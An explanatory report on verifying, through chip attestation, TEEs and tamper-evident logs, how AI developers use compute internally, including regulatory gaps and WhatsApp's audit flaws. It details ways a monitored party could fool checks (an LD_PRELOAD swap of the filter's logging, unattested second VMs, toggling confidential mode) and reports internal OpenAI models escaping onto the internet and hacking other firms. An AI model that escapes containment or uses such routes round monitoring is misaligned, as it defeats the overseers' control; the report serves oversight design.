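# Hardware verification of how AI developers use their own chips

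## Internal AI use and the claims that need checking

Hardware verification of AI use means using evidence from a company's AI chips and the equipment around them to check what the company does with the chips, so that outsiders don't have to take its word for it. These chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are accelerators built for AI computation, and they do two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by running the model over data and correcting the weights slightly each time. Inference runs the model with its weights fixed to produce output. Answering a customer's chatbot question is inference, and so is responding to a request from one of the company's own engineers or from an AI agent (a model that uses tools to work through a multi-step task) that the engineer has started. Internal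 use is the use of a model by staff or agents inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use the same model.

A good deal of internal inference supports training. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models. Companies also use models to filter training data and to grade other models' answers. All of this work runs on the chips as inference, even though it is used to produce a better model.

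A released model generates evidence that its maker does not control: user complaints, researchers' tests, press coverage and competitors' analyses. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only inside its company generates none of this evidence. They add that the internal version of a model can differ a lot from the public one. Companies run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let them read and modify private code and launch training runs. Outside tests of the public version therefore reveal rather little about what the internal one can do with its access.

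Public benchmarks measure capability, but as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes, they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That takes evidence from inside the companies. Toner and colleagues report that this evidence now comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that staff often start using a new model for research before the public knows about it.

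Developers' own figures suggest that internal use is already large. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 as work that its Claude models "lead", up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic derived the rating from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such ratings.

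### What regulators can learn today

Kwon and Casper examined four regulatory frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice for general-purpose models; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill in the US Congress. They found three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use. Second, the rules provide for assessing systems at fixed points or when the company chooses, but internal systems change continuously. Third, regulators have no independent way to find out what a company is running. The table summarizes their findings.

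| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | What prompts a new assessment or report? | What reaches the regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its "own use"; systems solely for scientific research are exempt | A material change in capability, as the company judges it | A high-level safety framework and serious-incident reports; detailed model reports only on market release |
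| California SB 53 | Yes, by name, but "extensive" internal use has no definition | The calendar (quarterly summaries) and the company's own criteria | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Confidential risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
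| AIREA (bill) | Developers would owe information, but the enforcement provision applies only to release outside the company | Annual plan updates to Congress | Code, training data and weights, on request |

The European entry is marked "probably" because coverage depends on how the Act is interpreted. Its provisions on general-purpose models refer to placing a model on the market, and an internal model is never offered there. However, a recital treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most internal models in operational use would be covered this way, and that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not count as exempt scientific research. Neither interpretation has been tested.

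Their example of the second gap is a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February, adding new tools and workflows. By March the system may be substantially different. If the company's own criteria classify each change as minor, it has no duty to disclose the changes until the next quarterly summary, which leaves out the underlying test data.

The lack of independent information matters most for verification because it creates a circular problem. A regulator needs to know a system's training compute, capabilities and use to establish that the rules apply, but it often cannot compel that information until it has established that they do. AIREA would let the Department of Energy demand a company's weights, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. New York's register will list the developers but not the systems they run internally. Officials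 will receive summaries under SB 53 and later under the RAISE Act, but neither law provides a mechanism for checking that the summaries match what happens inside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where on-site government inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data.

Little has changed since then. Later in 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, concluded that disclosure rules do not cover the vast majority of useful information on automated AI research. On its reading, neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which its internally deployed models got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Two bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act would give the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of internal-use risk. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a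 report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate AI research. The provisions IFP describes add to what a company must state but leave open how anyone would check the statement.

### Five claims and three tests

What should a company have to state about internal use in the first place? *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sorts the answer into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Chips hold little evidence about governance. They do hold evidence about usage, and about mitigations that take the form of software. Within those limits, a verifier might want to see five claims certified:

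1. The company runs only approved models, for instance models that have passed agreed safety tests.
2. It divides its compute between training, internal inference and customers as it has declared.
3. Its research agents stay under an agreed cap on compute.
4. The required monitoring runs on every internal request.
5. It has left no significant chip use undeclared.

Companies already publish statements close to some of these claims. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks all of its agents' actions before they take effect, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 actions. Outsiders cannot confirm that figure or that the monitor checks every action. Anthropic has also said that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in one week of July. IFP asks for a much fuller breakdown of actual compute across initial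 training, later training stages, other research and commercial inference.

The cap on research agents is the hardest of the five claims to state precisely, because it depends on what the agents are used for. One agent may rewrite training code while another fixes the billing system, using the same model on the same rack, and the arithmetic on the chip looks much the same. The claims about approved models and monitoring are easier to define, but they contain the words "only" and "every", so one undeclared cluster is enough to make them false.

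In this field, the company is called the prover and whoever checks it is called the verifier. Each of the prover's declarations has to pass three tests: accuracy (the records match what the chips did), compliance (the recorded activity obeys the rule), and completeness (no significant chip use is missing from the records).

A hypothetical developer declares 100,000 accelerators under a rule that research agents may use at most 10% of its compute. Its logs show agents on 9,000 of them, or 9%. The logs are accurate, so the declared use complies. But the developer also rents 5,000 undeclared accelerators in another building and runs research agents on all of them. The true share is 14,000 out of 105,000, or about 13%, even though every record the verifier has seen is correct. Checking the declared logs cannot reveal this, so verifying that the declaration is complete requires separate evidence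 about which chips exist and where they are.

How hard the tests need to be depends on how the prover is likely to behave. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, models the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. That seems a fair description of a large company with a reputation to protect and lawyers advising it. Such a prover also makes the verifier's job easier, because a good chance of being caught may be enough to deter it.

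### From export control to internal research

Shavit's paper was about how governments could confirm that nobody had used large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that broke agreed rules, and it took nuclear inspection as its precedent. The design has three parts, which correspond fairly closely to the three tests. Firmware on each chip logs occasional snapshots of the weights in its memory, inspectors compare a sample of those logs with the developer's account of its training runs, and governments track the chip supply so that no one can understate their holdings. The developer shows that it did not carry out a forbidden run largely by showing what its chips were doing instead.

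He left inference out, noting that once a model exists, someone can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware, because inference needs far less communication between chips than training does. This is a serious limit on the scheme when a model is stolen. It probably matters less for a developer with tens of thousands of agents at work, which can hardly run them on gaming cards, but a scheme for policing training runs would still need changes to cover internal inference.

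Export control was the other source. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers get round the restrictions, and a chip that could report its own location would help enforce them. The Chip Security Act is based on the same idea. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, studied such functions for export control in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider range. It defines a "hardware-enabled mechanism" as a function embedded in AI hardware that serves a policy goal, and it counts network equipment as well as accelerators. Its list includes location checks, proof of how many chips a company has linked together, licences without which a chip will not run, and verifiable reports on training and inference. One intended use was the reporting rule in a US executive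 order for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

Mechanisms designed for export control assume that the suspect is a buyer abroad and that the chip's designer is broadly on the same side as the government that writes the rule. With internal use, the suspect is the developer, who owns the chips, writes the software and controls the building. Google also designs its own accelerators. A mechanism that works against a smuggler may not work against a developer with that much control.

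Internal research drew more attention in 2026. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures at an early count and over 1,300 later. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement asks for the ability to slow down, and that the signatories disagree about whether to use it. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. By September, Anthropic's chief executive had gone further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must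 slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities.

The claims a verifier would have to check depend on what "pacing" means. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes it to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. Limits on training, which Shavit's design targets, would achieve much of this. IFP proposes instead that, past some threshold of risk, companies should have incentives to move compute and talent from the most dangerous automated research to safety work or products for customers. To check whether a company had done so, a verifier would need to know how it divided its compute and roughly what its internal inference was for.

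*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, a reply to the July letter by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, gives three examples of claims that technology could prove: that the model running on a given set of chips, "e.g. for internal AI R&D", is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations; that a set of chips is doing only inference; and that a training run follows agreed code and data. The company being checked would keep its weights, training data and customer data private. Amodo builds verification equipment and has an interest in the demand for it, though it also says that governments and companies still have to tell it which claims matter most.

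IFP raises a fair objection to hardware verification, which is that a government may be able to enforce rules within its own country through the threat of legal action, without any new technology. A company that lies to its own government risks penalties, and its employees may talk. The case for hardware is clearer between rival states, where neither side can subpoena the other. Within one country, hardware is mostly useful for detection, because the threat of prosecution deters less when the regulator would never learn of a violation.

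### Hash, signature and commitment

Nearly every scheme for this kind of checking uses three tools from cryptography. The first is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a public procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different one. With a sound procedure, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. A verifier who holds the hash of an approved model can therefore recognise that model later without ever having had a copy, provided that something trustworthy computes the hash of whatever is running.

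A digital signature shows who vouched for a message. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature for a specific message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the message and that nobody has altered the message since.

A commitment fixes a record at a given time without revealing it. The developer hashes today's usage log and gives the verifier only the hash. If the verifier asks for the log in three months, the developer must produce exactly that log, because an edited log would not match the hash. If a record is short or predictable, the developer first adds a long random number and keeps it secret until it reveals the record. Otherwise the verifier could hash every plausible entry until one matched, which for a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 would take at most 101 tries.

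None of these tools ensures that a record is true. A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one, and if its own staff hold the signing key, a signature is no better evidence than the developer's word. Designers of these schemes therefore try to put the key inside the chip, where the chip's owner cannot access it.

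## How a chip attests to the software it runs

A chip with its own signing key can produce an attestation, a signed report of the chip's identity and the software it loaded. Demand for attestation came largely from cloud computing, where customers process private data on machines that someone else owns. They want evidence that the owner has not changed the software or read the data.

### From a fused key to a signed report

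Nvidia has published only an outline of how its GPUs attest to their software. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest for the H100 by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique, permanent device identity key into fuses on each chip, and only a small security processor on the chip can read it. That processor appears to sign attestation reports with a second key, which it derives from the identities built into the silicon.

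When the GPU powers on, fixed code on the chip checks that Nvidia has signed the firmware and refuses to run it otherwise. This is secure boot, and as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain, it ensures that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has approved. An outsider also needs a record of what ran, and measured boot creates one. Before each stage of the start-up hands control to the next, it hashes the next stage and adds the hash to a register, a small protected store that software can extend but not overwrite. The rule for extending it is:

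new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

Suppose a chip starts up in four stages and the developer alters the code for the third. The second stage hashes the altered code before running it, so the register holds a different value from then on, even though the fourth stage is unchanged. The altered code cannot restore the expected value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to a chosen result. The short string in the register at the end therefore identifies the whole sequence of code.

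The verifier sends the chip a nonce, which is a fresh random number. The chip puts the nonce in a report with its measurements and firmware versions, then signs the report. Without the nonce, a developer could save a report made while the chip was running approved software, change the software, and present the old report as current.

To trust a signed attestation report, a verifier must know whose key signed it. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the system that runs AI on WhatsApp users' messages, describes how AMD's processors make this possible. A key specific to the chip and its firmware version signs the report. An AMD signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. WhatsApp's app has the root key and a list of revoked signing keys built in, so it can follow the certificates from the report back to AMD. This assumes that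 AMD guards its own keys and that the chip's owner, who can open the machine, cannot extract the chip's key.

Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with the hashes it expects. For Nvidia's firmware and drivers, those reference values come from Nvidia. A local verifier avoids calling Nvidia's service for each check, but it still needs Nvidia's reference values and certificate status, according to the documentation for Intel's verification service, which accepts evidence from Nvidia GPUs. For the developer's own software, the expected hash must come from someone who has reviewed the code.

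### Joining the CPU's report to the GPU's

A GPU's report covers its firmware, driver and settings, but a regulator would also want to know which model is running and whether requests are logged. A program on an ordinary processor (CPU) controls both and sends the GPU its work. The GPU's report would be the same for an approved model and a forbidden one, so the verifier also needs an attestation from the CPU.

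Servers often run several virtual machines, which are software-defined computers that share one physical machine. A control program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and hashes the machine's initial contents at launch. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Each is a kind of trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read and whose software an outsider can check. Nvidia extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept it in Blackwell, which includes the B200 and B300. The GPU protection works only with a CPU that has SEV-SNP or TDX.

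WhatsApp's system joins the two attestations in this order:

1. A security processor on the AMD chip hashes the firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), the kernel's launch settings and a small start-up program.
2. The start-up program checks the main file system against a hash that it carries.
3. Software in the virtual machine requests the GPU's signed report, checks it and compares it with Nvidia's reference values. If a check fails, the virtual machine shuts down.
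4. The GPU driver opens an encrypted session with the GPU.
5. An attestation agent checks the application and other files, such as the model, and adds their hashes to the evidence for the outside verifier.

The outside verifier can then rely on the CPU's report for the GPU too. That report shows that the virtual machine contains the code that checks the GPU, and this code would have stopped the start-up if the GPU had failed that check. According to Meta, confidential mode locks the GPU's debugging interface and performance counters, so a verifier could not easily combine this mode with checks that read those counters.

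### Several GPUs, and the cost

The largest models do not fit on one GPU. Hopper allows a group of connected GPUs to be assigned to one confidential virtual machine, but the NVLink connections between them carry unencrypted data. Blackwell encrypts those connections. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested confidential groups on a server with eight Blackwell B300s, which the operator can divide into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Two GPUs in one group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second, and two separate groups ran at the same time, isolated from each other. A bug in the control software prevented a working test of all eight together, although Nvidia lists that configuration as supported. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models across eight B200s in confidential mode.

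Yin and Wang also found that attestation does not cover the program that sets up the connections between GPUs, or the routing tables it writes. The program runs on the host, outside the confidential virtual machine. A cloud customer has to trust the cloud company to set up these connections correctly. When a developer runs its own servers, the developer under inspection controls the unattested program.

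Estimates of the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third:

| Work in confidential mode | Loss of throughput | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Inference on one B200, tuned software | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on eight B200s, tuned software, long answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one B200, one common package as shipped | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
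| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference on one B300, steady moderate traffic | About 1% | Yin and Wang |
| Inference on one B300, busy, mixture-of-experts models | 25–28% | Yin and Wang |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks.

Yin and Wang measured arithmetic on the GPU at 99.8% of normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and instructions. The GPU cannot read the CPU's encrypted memory directly, so everything passes between them in encrypted form through a staging area. Asad and Grunseid found that each batch of instructions takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit. One small model needed about 185 submissions for each step of its output, which lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Grouping the instructions removes most of this delay. The slowdown from encryption between GPUs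 is harder to avoid. It reduces bandwidth by about 10–18%, and affects training most because the GPUs exchange results constantly.

For internal inference, the performance loss looks acceptable once engineers have tuned the software. Developers would be more reluctant to give up a tenth of a training budget. Both pairs of researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing, and Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Still, both studies found that communication causes most of the loss and that better software recovers much of it. Neither measured traffic between servers, which large training runs depend on.

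### A claim about research agents

Suppose a developer claims that its research agents run only on model M, and that a filter logs every request before M receives it. The attested virtual machine would contain M, the inference engine (the program that runs the model) and the filter. The measurement has to cover everything that could make the claim false:

| Item | What the developer could do if the measurement left it out |
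|---|---|
| Firmware, kernel and launch settings | Load an operating system that bypasses the filter |
| Inference engine | Switch to another model after start-up |
| Filter code | Drop some of the requests from the log |
| Filter rules and thresholds | Exempt a group of users while the code stays the same |
| Weights of M | Run a different or further-trained model under M's name |
| Network settings | Open a second route to the engine that avoids the filter |
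| Environment variables and other start-up options | Turn logging off, or load extra code |

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns against hashing the weights too early in the loading process or leaving the order of the numbers loosely defined. Engines often compress weights as they load them, so an early hash can miss those changes. A poor scheme could let two models with quite different behaviour share a hash, even if the hash function is sound.

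The developer can also set up M to run only if a separate key server accepts the report. The weights are stored encrypted on disk, and the server holds the decryption key. When the virtual machine starts, it generates a key pair and includes the public key in its report. The server checks the report and, if the hashes are correct, sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can read it. A virtual machine with an altered filter would have a different measurement, so it would not receive the key and could not run M.

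In a commercial service, this protects the model's owner from the company that operates the machines. The protection is much weaker when a developer runs its own model internally. The developer trained M and presumably has an unencrypted copy somewhere, so withholding a key from the developer as a whole achieves little, though it would still stop an engineer or an agent who has no access to that copy. To bind the developer itself, the weights would have to leave training already encrypted, under a key that the developer could not use without the verifier. That probably means attesting the training machines too, which would cause a larger slowdown.

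The auditor first has to read the source code of the filter, the engine and the start-up programs. It also has to read the configuration, because a single line in a rules file could exempt one team's agents. Then it has to confirm that the software the chip hashed was built from that source. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and libraries gets an identical file. The auditor can then compile its own copy and compare hashes. As Gloria Z notes, most software doesn't build this way, because details of the particular build end up in the compiled file. The usual substitute is a build service that signs a statement of which source it compiled, but the auditor then has to trust that service too.

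The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed WhatsApp's feature for summarizing messages, mainly by reading source code. The review covered the virtual machine's settings, the services inside it, the prompts, the GPU configuration, the logging and the bootloader. CyberInsider reports that it took 115 person-days. Meta now releases a new version of the base system every week, and an AI developer's research software may well change faster, so a regulator could hardly repeat a review of that size for every version. It would be more practical to keep the filter and the model loader small and separate from the rest of the software, and to require approval only when one of them changes.

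### What private-inference services show their users

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already offer AI services built on this kind of attestation, and Gloria Z finds that they work in much the same way. The user's software checks the attestation before it sends any data, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The companies publish hashes of their software in transparency logs, let outsiders inspect the code, or do both. Users get evidence that a known version of the software will process their data and that the operator cannot read that data. An auditor could request the same evidence without seeing anyone's messages. Apple's and Google's designs also mention protected areas on accelerators, including Google's own TPUs, which matters because a scheme limited to Nvidia's chips would miss much of Google's computing.

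WhatsApp's version comes closest to the claim about model M. The internet company Cloudflare keeps a log of approved hashes, and WhatsApp's app refuses to connect to a virtual machine whose software is not in that log. Meta makes the programs available to eligible researchers but keeps the models and system prompts private, publishing only their hashes. A user can therefore confirm that the model is one Meta logged, but learns nothing about how it behaves. A regulator that had tested M and recorded its hash would learn more from the same check, because it would have its own test results for the model.

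Tinfoil covers settings that might otherwise go unmeasured by putting them in a configuration file for its virtual machine and including the file's hash in the measured launch settings. The first program to run enforces that file, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. For the research agents, such a file could specify M's hash and require all traffic to pass through the filter.

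With these services, the user's phone withholds the data when a check fails. When a developer uses its own chips internally, the same company controls both the agents and the server, so an agent that skips the check still gets its answer. An independent party would have to hold the key or regularly request the reports for a failed check to have any consequence.

### What the auditors of WhatsApp found

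Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 problems, eight of them high-severity, that the security firm found in WhatsApp's system over 12 weeks of work before launch. The firm's later *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) traces several of the worst to data that the system used but never measured.

One problem was that the virtual machine loaded environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts, after it had taken the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have set one called LD_PRELOAD, which makes a program load extra code, and used that code to copy users' messages. The attestation would still have matched. With the research agents, the same method could replace the filter's logging function with one that does nothing. Meta now restricts the characters that environment variables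 can contain and checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

Another weakness involved the tables that tell the operating system what hardware is present. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor could have used them to describe a fake device with access to any part of the virtual machine's memory. A developer that owns its servers also runs the hypervisor, so it would be well placed to try this. Meta fixed the problem with a custom bootloader that verifies the tables, so tampering with them changes the measurement.

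WhatsApp's app also accepted the firmware version that the CPU reported instead of checking it against AMD's certificate, so an old version with known vulnerabilities could have passed as a new one. The attestation report contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one machine could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely to run a fake server. Meta fixed both flaws. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the two audits also found that the system at first made no security checks on the Nvidia GPUs and that the virtual machines had unnecessary network interfaces through which data could leak.

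By launch, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It chose to leave the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and explained why. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to implementation mistakes rather than to the idea of a TEE, though it expects other systems to repeat them. That is encouraging for a developer that wants sound attestations, as Meta presumably did when it hired the auditors. But a developer with something to hide could leave a similar gap on purpose, and an auditor who found it would struggle to tell whether it was deliberate.

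### What a valid report leaves open

All these measurements describe software as it loads. After start-up, someone who exploits a flaw in the kernel can replace a library or change a setting without changing the measurements. A program can also be measured but never run. A nonce shows that the chip signed the report recently, but the hashes inside may date from a launch three weeks earlier. Designers respond by removing tools that an intruder would use, such as command shells and package managers, and by restarting machines often. Meta, for example, reboots its confidential virtual machines regularly. When research agents write code, running it on separate machines from the filter would also help.

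A matching hash shows which code a machine started with, but it is no evidence that the code obeys a rule. A filter that skips every request from one team will have a hash as stable as that of a filter with no exceptions. If an auditor has read the code and found it compliant, that finding applies to every machine with the same hash, and so does any mistake in it, such as a missed exception.

The word "only" is the hardest part of the developer's claim to verify. An attestation covers one virtual machine, and as Gloria Z points out, the hypervisor could start a second one that uses a different model or has no filter. The first cannot detect the second because the two are isolated from each other. Nvidia's software supports this arrangement for ordinary commercial reasons, and its release notes describe several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. The owner can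 also move a GPU from one virtual machine to another. Confidential mode is a setting that takes effect when the GPU resets, so the owner could turn it off between two attestations and use the GPU for undeclared work. Valid reports from every declared machine would show that model M ran behind the filter there, but the agents could be using another model on the same servers an hour later.

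## Recording chip use in committed logs

An attestation describes the software that a machine started with. To learn what the machine did after that, a verifier needs a log and some assurance that nobody has edited it. A company with thousands of accelerators already records which jobs ran on which chips, because its scheduling software depends on this information. Several proposals would make these records usable as evidence, either by having hardware write them or by using hashes to commit to their contents while the jobs run.

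### What a log has to contain

Suppose a research agent asks model M to rewrite part of a training program. To support claims about internal use, the log entry for that request would need five kinds of information:

| Information | What the verifier can do with it |
|---|---|
| Start and end times | Add up chip-hours and look for gaps |
| Identity of each chip | Match the entry to the developer's list of chips |
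| Hash of the model's weights | Confirm that M is an approved model |
| Hashes of the input and output | Check later that the developer has produced the original prompt and answer |
| Type of job | Work out the split between training, internal inference and customers |

If the developer also claims that a monitor checks every action its agents take, the log needs entries for the monitor's runs too. The verifier could then look for actions with no matching monitor run.

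A verifier may later want to rerun the request to check whether M gives the recorded answer. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* lists what else the log would need for that: the exact type of chip, the number format of the weights, how the developer split the model across chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is how many requests the chips processed together. All of these affect how the chips round their arithmetic. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the developer could record the rest once for each deployment.

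The developer would keep the log and send the verifier only a commitment to it. A hash tree lets the developer prove one entry without handing over the whole day's log, which it would have to do if the commitment were a single hash of that log. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value is left, called the root. The developer sends the root to the verifier each day. To prove one entry out of a million without revealing the others, the developer hands over that entry and about 20 other hashes, which are enough for the verifier to recompute the root.

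A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to a true one, so it matters which fields come from a source the developer does not control.

### Recording on the chip

When a developer splits a large model across many chips, each chip holds a slice of the weights. During training the slice changes at every step, which makes it a kind of fingerprint of the run so far. In Shavit's design, firmware briefly freezes the chip at random times, copies the slice to storage that the developer controls, and hashes it. The hash either stays on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or goes to a server that the verifier trusts, in which case the chip waits for an acknowledgement before resuming. The times are random so that the developer can't predict them and swap in other weights just beforehand.

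The snapshots can be infrequent. Shavit's worked example assumes an average of one per chip every ten days. If the limit on a training run were roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations, inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year from a developer with 100,000 Nvidia H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run that used twice the limit. If the limit were about 400 times smaller, the size of GPT-3's training run, they would need to examine around 24,300 chips a year.

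Shavit suggests in a footnote that the same method could cover inference. Inference is easier in one way, because the weights do not change. Every snapshot of the same slice gives the same hash, which the verifier can compare with the hashes of approved models. But snapshots this rare could miss short jobs. An unapproved model running on 100 chips for five hours would leave two snapshots on average, and none about one time in eight. A snapshot of the weights also contains no prompts or answers, so it does not help the verifier find out what the model was doing.

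The firmware also needs the location of the weights in memory, which varies from program to program. Shavit's main suggestion is to log the region where the developer claims the weights are stored, along with a copy of the compiled code, so an inspector can check the claim later.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that before a job runs, the developer must declare whether it is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. System software, which secure boot protects from replacement, would compare the declaration with the code and with how data moves while the job runs. For example, a job declared as inference should not keep changing its weights. The software would then sign a certificate for the job, or sign a log of the data so that the verifier can check it later. Baker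 and colleagues say that checking a declaration against deliberately obscured code is an open problem.

A developer that ran a forbidden job could delete the job's certificate. Baker and colleagues propose several defences. The chip could keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued, which the verifier would compare with the number received. The chip could also restrict its own functions unless it regularly got a receipt for its certificates.

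Another defence is to record on each certificate how many GPU-hours the job took. A developer with 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month. If its certificates add up to 6.6 million, it has to explain the other 600,000, which is equivalent to about 833 GPUs running all month. Repairs and idle time will account for some of that. This check works only if the verifier knows how many GPUs the developer has.

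Snapshots and certificates both rely on firmware or system software that the chip prevents its owner from replacing. This protection is weaker when the owner also designs the chip, as Google does.

### Adding a separate processor

One response is to have a separate device do the recording instead of the accelerator. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose putting a small "Guarantee Processor" next to each accelerator, inside an enclosure that reveals or reacts to tampering. The processor could be part of a new chip, a card in a spare slot, or a replacement for the accelerator's network card. A network card suits this role because traffic to other servers already passes through it. The processor would be much simpler than an accelerator, and its makers could publish the design for outsiders to inspect.

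The simplest use of the processor is to take hashed snapshots of memory at random, much as in Shavit's scheme, and to log the small programs that the CPU sends to the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten of these programs a second and that each takes about a kilobyte to describe. Each accelerator would therefore add only about 10 kilobytes a second to the log, but a job on 100,000 accelerators would add about a gigabyte a second, so no single device could hold the whole log for long.

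The logs could also work like an aircraft's black box, staying in the data centre unopened unless something goes wrong. This would suit internal use fairly well. After an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026, investigators would have a record that the developer could not have rewritten.

Petrie and Aarne also describe how the processors could count the operations behind a result when many accelerators contribute to it. Each processor keeps a running count for its own accelerator. When accelerator A sends data to accelerator B, A's count goes with it, and B's processor adds the count to a list with one line per accelerator. If A has done 5 units of work and B has done 3, the total for the result on B is 8. Because every line has an identity number, the processors don't count the same work twice when B sends its result back. A list covering a million accelerators takes only about 30 megabytes.

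A developer could cheat by stopping a run, saving the half-trained model, and loading it again as new outside data, which resets the count to zero. To prevent this, the processor hashes all incoming data, and an auditor confirms either where the data came from or that it is old. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and outside data has to wait three months, a developer would need ten rounds and at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> by restarting.

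This method measures training runs better than it measures the work of research agents. An agent may contribute a few kilobytes of code that make the next training run much more efficient. The design logs small amounts of data but lets them in without explanation, so the agent's code could enter without any of the agent's operations being counted. Requiring a full account of every agent's work would instead count too much, because agents edit code all over the company and nearly all of its computing would soon count towards every new model.

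### Hashing the traffic in and out

A network tap copies the data on a link so that a device can hash it. It needs no special features in the accelerator, and engineers could add it to existing data centres. The difficulty is the volume of data. Baker and colleagues put the data rate at terabytes per second for the links of individual chips and about 100 gigabytes per second for the links between servers. A tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds.

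Much less data crosses the outer boundary of a group of accelerators, because the traffic there during inference is mostly prompts and answers. The Oxford paper *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. Each gateway sits just inside the point where traffic is decrypted, hashes the contents of the packets in groups, and sends the verifier only the hashes.

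The developer keeps a manifest, a list of what each hash covers, because a hash of a group of packets is of little use unless someone knows what was in them. In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets, and each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word). If one prompt produces a 120-token answer and the next produces a 70-token answer, the first hash covers the whole first answer and tokens 1 to 30 of the second, and the next hash starts at token 31. If the verifier asks about the first hash, the developer looks it up in the manifest and supplies both prompts and the matching parts of the answers. A checking facility then rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them again.

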